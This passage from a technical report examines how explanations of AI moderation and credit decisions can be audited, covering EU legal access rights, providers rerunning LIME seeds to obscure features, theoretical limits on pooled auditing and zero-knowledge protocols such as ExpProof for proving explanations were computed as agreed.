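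Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 and recommends Azure AI Content Safety instead. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old service makes a yes-or-no classification for each type of content, while the new one assigns severity levels in categories such as hate and violence. An auditor who used the new service to explain an old decision would be explaining a different classifier.

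Amazon Comprehend no longer offers some features to new customers, including its classifier for unsafe prompts, according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*. These features do not include toxicity detection, which AWS's *DetectToxicContent* still documents.

Outsiders can no longer exactly reproduce the 2024 audit's word list for OpenAI's service. The audit's last queries date from August 2024, before OpenAI released its current moderation model, and OpenAI withdrew its older text-only moderation models from the API in October 2025.

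### What access the law gives

The three EU provisions most relevant to an auditor differ in who gets access and what they can access, but none requires an explanation to be reproducible.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The audit covers the platform's duties under the Act, including the statement of reasons under Article 17. If the platform uses attributions in these statements, an auditor could therefore ask for the items in the disclosure list and rerun a sample of explanations. The article does not require this test, and it gives no access to outsiders whom the platform has not hired.

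Under Article 40, a regulator can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems. Researchers who pass a vetting procedure can request data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to freedom of expression, and the measures against those risks. Detailed rules for these requests have been in force since 29 October 2025. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that threatens its security or trade secrets. It is unclear whether the right to data includes sending thousands of new texts to a moderation classifier. A request for stored perturbations and scores would fit the wording more easily, but the platform may not have kept them.

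Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The annex includes systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants, but not ordinary content moderation. Someone refused a loan may therefore have this right, but the person who wrote the toy comment does not.

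Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is open to argument whether a loan applicant can already rely on it. A list of attributions that changed with every seed would be hard to defend as "meaningful", but the article does not require explanations to be repeatable or give the applicant a right to query the model.

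## How to check a provider who may not be trusted

An auditor who reruns an explanation can check whether the published numbers are typical of the provider's scheme. But most people who receive an explanation can't query the classifier, so they depend on a provider who may want the decision to look harmless. Researchers have worked out how much these people can learn by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive. Others have built a cryptographic protocol that takes some choices away from the provider.

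### Publishing the best of many valid runs

Suppose a lender reports the five features with the largest attributions whenever it refuses a loan. For one applicant, postcode ranks fifth in the limit explanation, and the lender would rather not mention it. Each attribution has a standard error of 0.01, so the lender can rerun LIME with new seeds until the sixth feature overtakes postcode.

| Gap between postcode and the sixth feature | Chance that one run omits postcode | Average number of runs needed |
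|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24% | 4 |
| 0.03 | 1.7% | 59 |
| 0.05 | 0.02% | 4,900 |

At three seconds per run, 59 runs take about three minutes. Each run is genuine, so the lender can publish the seed, code and settings for the one it chose, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same five features. They can't tell from the published list that the lender discarded the other 58 runs.

Requiring a larger sample would stop the lender from shopping for seeds. With 100 times as many perturbations, the standard error falls to 0.001, and the lender would need more than a trillion runs on average to reverse a gap of 0.01. But the lender could still shop for a scheme, for example by choosing background data that reverses the sign of an attribution, and a larger sample would not remove the difference between schemes. A dishonest provider can also manipulate explanations in other ways.

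### Explanations between parties with opposed interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial contexts. Everyone wants the most useful explanation in a cooperative context, such as debugging a model, but the provider and the recipient have opposing interests in an adversarial one, such as a refused loan.

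They argue that people want explanations in order to trust a system, challenge a decision or do better next time, and that an explanation serves these purposes only if it is true. But a complicated model's decision has no single true reason. The provider can choose the explanation method, its parameters, the reference data and even the model, and every choice can be defensible. A provider who deals with the same people for years might be honest to keep their trust, but someone refused a loan may never deal with that lender again.

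Bordt and colleagues explained one prediction of an income model with four methods to show how much freedom a provider has. A version of SHAP for decision trees gave the first feature a large attribution, while DiCE ranked the ninth feature highest. For each person in the German Credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the input that would have reversed the decision.

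A provider can also influence the explanation by choosing the model. A linear regression and a random forest for predicting diabetes agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed for a person to whom both gave the same prediction. These results show that it would be hard to prove a provider had chosen badly, because each explanation may answer a different question or describe a different model without being wrong.

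Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can query a model to ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions for different groups on data the examiner has chosen. They argue that even with the source code and training data, the examiner would have no standard for calling an explanation correct.

The best reply accepts that no explanation is uniquely correct and makes a narrower claim that can be checked. For example, deleting "idiot" from the toy comment either lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7 or does not, even though nobody can say whether the word's true weight is 0.4, 0.2 or 0. Any attribution can be checked in the same way once the parties have fixed the perturbation scheme, the sample size and the method of drawing the seed. If they fix these before the decision, the provider has no choices left to make for a particular applicant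 and only has to prove that it did the calculation.

This reply works only if someone other than the provider chooses the scheme. Otherwise, a lender could try 20 schemes on last year's refusals and adopt the one that ranks postcode lowest on average.

Testing the model directly is sound advice for a regulator who can send queries, but it is little help to an applicant who has one decision, one explanation and no legal right to query the model.

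### What people can learn by pooling their explanations

Applicants could compare the decisions and explanations they received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves limits on what applicants could learn this way. In its framework, an auditor receives $n$ points drawn at random from the population, the classifier's decision on each, and the provider's explanation of each decision. The auditor cannot query the provider on any other inputs.

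An explanation of the decision on point $x$ has two parts: a region $R_x$ around the point and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to match the real classifier $f$ inside that region. Two quantities describe it:

$$L(x)=\Pr\big[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\,\big|\,x'\in R_x\big],\qquad \Lambda(x)=\Pr\big[x'\in R_x\big].$$

Here $x'$ is a random member of the population. The local loss $L(x)$ is the share of people in the region for whom the explanation predicts the wrong decision. If 50 applicants fall in the region and the explanation predicts the wrong decision for five of them, the local loss is about 0.1. The local mass $\Lambda(x)$ is the share of the population that the region covers. The locality of the whole set of explanations, $\lambda$, is the smallest local mass at any point.

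The auditor picks a threshold $\gamma$ and tries to estimate the share of explanations with a local loss of at least $\gamma$. This is a minimal test, because an explanation can match the classifier well and still mislead. For example, a provider could get a local loss of zero by shrinking each region to a single point.

#### The two bounds

Let $\epsilon$ be the permitted error, both in the estimated share and, as a proportion, in the threshold. The lower bound states that an auditor can fail with probability at least one third if

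$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small $\epsilon$, the number of points needed therefore grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. The result holds for every auditing method in the sense that some classifier and some set of explanations will defeat it. It does not mean that every provider's explanations are this hard to check.

The upper bound comes from an explicit procedure that splits the points into two groups and uses one to test the explanations of the other. Up to logarithmic factors, it succeeds with about

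$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon^2}$$

points. The two bounds nearly agree on how the required number depends on $\lambda$, but they are far apart in absolute terms. For $\epsilon=0.01$, $\gamma=0.25$ and regions that cover a billionth of the population, the constants in the proof rule out success with up to about 70,000 points, while the upper bound is on the order of $10^{14}$.

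#### Why one point per region tells the auditor so little

An auditor can measure an explanation's local loss only if other people's points fall in its region. The proof shows why rough estimates, even from many regions, may not add up to a good overall estimate.

Suppose one provider's explanations have a local loss of 0.2 in every region, while a second provider's have a loss of 0.1 in half the regions and 0.3 in the other half. If an explanation counts as bad when its loss exceeds 0.25, none of the first provider's explanations are bad, but half of the second provider's are. An auditor who sees only one test point in each region can't tell the providers apart, however many regions there are, because 20% of the points contradict the explanation in both cases. With two points in each region, the auditor can start to tell them apart, because both points contradict the explanation 4% of the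 time for the first provider and 5% for the second.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct cases in which the points in a region carry no information unless the auditor has at least $m$ of them, where $m$ is of the order of $1/\epsilon$. With $1/\lambda$ separate regions of equal size, a rough count gives about $(n\lambda)^m/(\lambda\,m!)$ as the expected number of regions that contain $m$ points. This number stays below one until $n$ reaches roughly $(m/e)\,\lambda^{-(1-1/m)}$, which has the same form as the lower bound when $m$ is proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

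#### The sphere example

The bounds matter only if real explanations cover small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate how this can happen, using data on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions with slightly different radii. The classifier gives one label to the inner and outer spheres and the other to the middle one.

A linear explanation divides its region with a flat boundary, which cannot separate the spheres if the region is large enough for them to curve noticeably within it. A region small enough for the spheres to look flat contains very little of the data. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball must either have a local loss of at least 1/6 or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. That fraction is one in 81 for $d=5$, about one in 20,000 for $d=10$ and one in 1.16 billion for $d=20$. If ten million people pooled their explanations in the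 20-dimensional case, the chance that anyone else fell in a given region of that size would be less than 1%.

The example is artificial, and a dataset with 20 columns may behave like one with far fewer dimensions because its columns are related. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of images also cover tiny regions, but do not measure this. They expect Anchors to remain auditable on tables with few columns, because that method tries to make its regions as large as possible.

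#### Shapley values and chosen queries

The theorems do not cover methods based on Shapley values, such as KernelSHAP, because these methods do not define a region or a local classifier. LIME fits the framework only loosely because it weights perturbations by distance instead of stating a region. People who pooled LIME explanations would therefore know less than the theorems assume.

The theorems also don't cover auditors who choose their own queries. An auditor who can generate realistic points inside a region and send them to the classifier doesn't have to wait for other applicants to fall there. By a standard inequality, about 740 such queries are enough to estimate the local loss of one explanation to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the dimension or the size of the region. The result is therefore an argument for giving auditors query access, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg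 conclude that auditing needs a third party with more access to the model.

### When explanations shorten an audit

If the provider is truthful, explanations can save an auditor many queries. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether a model's decision ever changes when only one feature, such as sex, changes. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1% of all pairs get different decisions, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding such a pair.

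One counterfactual explanation is enough to check whether a linear classifier uses a feature such as sex. The nearest input with the opposite decision lies in the direction of the classifier's weights, so only features with a weight of zero keep their values. If the counterfactual leaves sex unchanged, the classifier does not use that feature.

Anchors are not guaranteed to reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, because a truthful provider can return an anchor that adds almost no information beyond the decision. But in a test with more typical anchors on the Adult data, the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries to learn the classifier to the same accuracy.

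For decision trees, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the decision. The auditor looks for the feature on that path and, if it isn't there, changes one value to explore another branch. The table gives average query counts over 1,000 audits.

| Data and feature checked | Nodes in the tree | With decision paths | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
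| Adult, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit, sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These savings disappear if the provider lies. A provider could return a counterfactual that leaves sex unchanged even though the classifier uses sex. The auditor can check with one query that the counterfactual gets a different decision, but showing that no closer input does can be very hard.

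Checking anchors can take more queries than auditing without them. An auditor needs about 740 queries to measure an anchor's accuracy to within 0.05, while about 60 random pairs would probably reveal a feature that affects 5% of pairs. The *XAudit* paper therefore recommends random testing when the provider is likely to lie, which agrees with Bordt and colleagues. If a provider answers every query from a model other than the one it actually uses, the auditor cannot detect it. For that case, Yadav and colleagues suggest that the provider hand its model to a trusted third party who answers the queries.

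### Proving that LIME was run as agreed

ExpProof, a protocol by Yadav and colleagues, lets a provider prove that it computed an explanation correctly while keeping its model secret. It uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. With a commitment, the provider publishes a short string that keeps a value hidden but prevents the provider from changing it later. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on hidden values gave a stated result, without revealing anything else about those values.

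The protocol has five steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's parameters and another to a secret random number, $r_p$. The type of model and the LIME settings are public.
2. The customer submits an input and a second random number, $r_v$.
3. The provider adds the two numbers and feeds the sum into a hash function, which turns it into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. This sequence determines the perturbations.
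4. The provider runs the model on the input and all the perturbations, fits the linear surrogate and selects the top features.
5. The provider returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which the customer checks.

Neither the provider nor the customer can control the seed. Suppose each picks a single digit, and the seed is the last digit of their sum. If the provider has committed to 7 and the customer picks at random, the seed is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9. The customer cannot control the seed either, because the 7 is hidden.

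The proof covers the whole chain from the commitments to the final list. Checking the surrogate is easier than fitting it again. The provider's coefficients $w$ should minimise

$$p(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y-b-Zw\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where $Z$ holds the $n$ perturbations, $y$ the model's outputs, $b$ the intercept and $\alpha$ the lasso penalty (kernel weights, if used, rescale $Z$ and $y$). A related calculation, the dual problem, yields a number that can never exceed the minimum of $p$. If the provider supplies such a number and it is within a small tolerance of $p(w)$, the coefficients must be close to optimal.

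The tolerance needs to be tight. With no kernel and perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.2, a tolerance of 0.0001 would let a provider change one coefficient by about 0.07 and still pass.

#### Tests on small models

Yadav and colleagues tested the protocol on three income and credit datasets. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, or several hundred parameters, and the random forests had five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 perturbations and reported five features. They also tested BorderLIME, which first finds a nearby point with the opposite decision and explains the model there. This avoids empty explanations for inputs so far from the decision boundary that every perturbation gets the same decision.

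| Method and model | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, neural network | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| LIME, random forest | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| BorderLIME, neural network | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| BorderLIME, random forest | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.25 KB |

The table shows the version with Gaussian perturbations and no kernel. Across all the versions of standard LIME tested on neural networks, making a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking it took 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 KB. Because checking is so fast, a customer needs far less computing power than the server, which had 64 processors and 256 GB of memory.

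### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the provider followed the agreed scheme, but not that the scheme is good. If the agreed kernel width makes an influential column disappear from the explanation, as in the ten-column linear model, the proof can still be valid.

The jointly drawn seed prevents the provider from choosing a favourable sample, but it does not reduce seed noise. With 300 perturbations, standard errors are about four times as large as with LIME's default of 5,000. Two correctly computed explanations of the same refusal could therefore list different features, each with a valid proof. If the provider allowed it, a customer could reduce the noise by submitting the same input several times with different random numbers and averaging the results.

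A provider might also abandon a run if it dislikes the result. It learns $r_v$ before it has to reply, so it could compute the explanation, claim a technical fault and ask for a new number. The rules for using the protocol would have to treat a missing reply as a failed check.

The proof ties the explanation to the committed model but cannot show that this model made the real decision. A bank could use another model, or a loan officer could overrule the committed one. If the proved output differs from the decision the customer received, the customer has evidence of a problem. A match is weaker evidence that the bank used the committed model, because different models often agree, as the two diabetes models did on 94% of their predictions. The commitment must also be public, or the bank could commit to different models for different customers.

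Checking how the provider trained the model is a separate problem that requires a proof of training. For language models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for one 512-token challenge, plus roughly two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. A full training run processes far more text than one challenge.

### Work in 2026 and the cost for larger models

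*Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026), the closest 2026 successor, combines proofs of small image networks' outputs with proofs of a different kind of explanation, class activation maps, which use a network's internal activations to highlight parts of an image. In the paper's example, a classifier checks satellite images before a blockchain program issues carbon credits, and a human jury uses the maps to settle disputes. The maps need no random perturbations, so nobody has to agree on a sampling seed. But the results do not show how much computation a proof of LIME or KernelSHAP would take for a larger model.

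The extra time can be roughly estimated because most of it would go to proving the model's output on every perturbation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for GPT-2 Small, which is about the size of many text classifiers. *Sable* (2026) reports a much faster system for a model with 32 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows each time multiplied by 300, excluding the time needed to prove the sampling and the regression.

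| Measurement | Model | Time to prove one output | 300 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 32 hours |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens | 104 seconds | 9 hours |
| *Sable*, scaled to 100 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B | 1.5 to 2.4 seconds | 8 to 12 minutes |

The systems ran on different hardware, and Sable's rate may be worse for short texts. Sable also lacks the zero-knowledge property, so it would not protect a confidential model. According to *Sable*, another system, FlashProve, has this property and requires similar computation per active parameter and token.

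The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* makes a proof in milliseconds by opening only the values along a path through the network. Each proof includes the weights along that path and is about 3.4 MB, so the proofs for 300 perturbations total roughly 1 GB.

Explanations of language model refusals would take longer to prove, because each answer is partly random. In the earlier toy request, a standard error of 0.02 required 1,600 answers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for published systems. If each request and answer together had 100 tokens, proving all 1,600 would take between 53 minutes and 40 hours. The proof would also have to cover the random choice of words, or the provider could rerun the model until it gave a convenient answer.

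*ZK-Value* (2026) produces zero-knowledge proofs of Shapley-type scores in seconds to minutes, but the scores measure the value of training data, not the influence of features on a decision. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact Shapley values and guaranteed bounds for neural networks. A third party with access to the network could reject a published attribution that fell outside these bounds, without knowing which seed the provider used.
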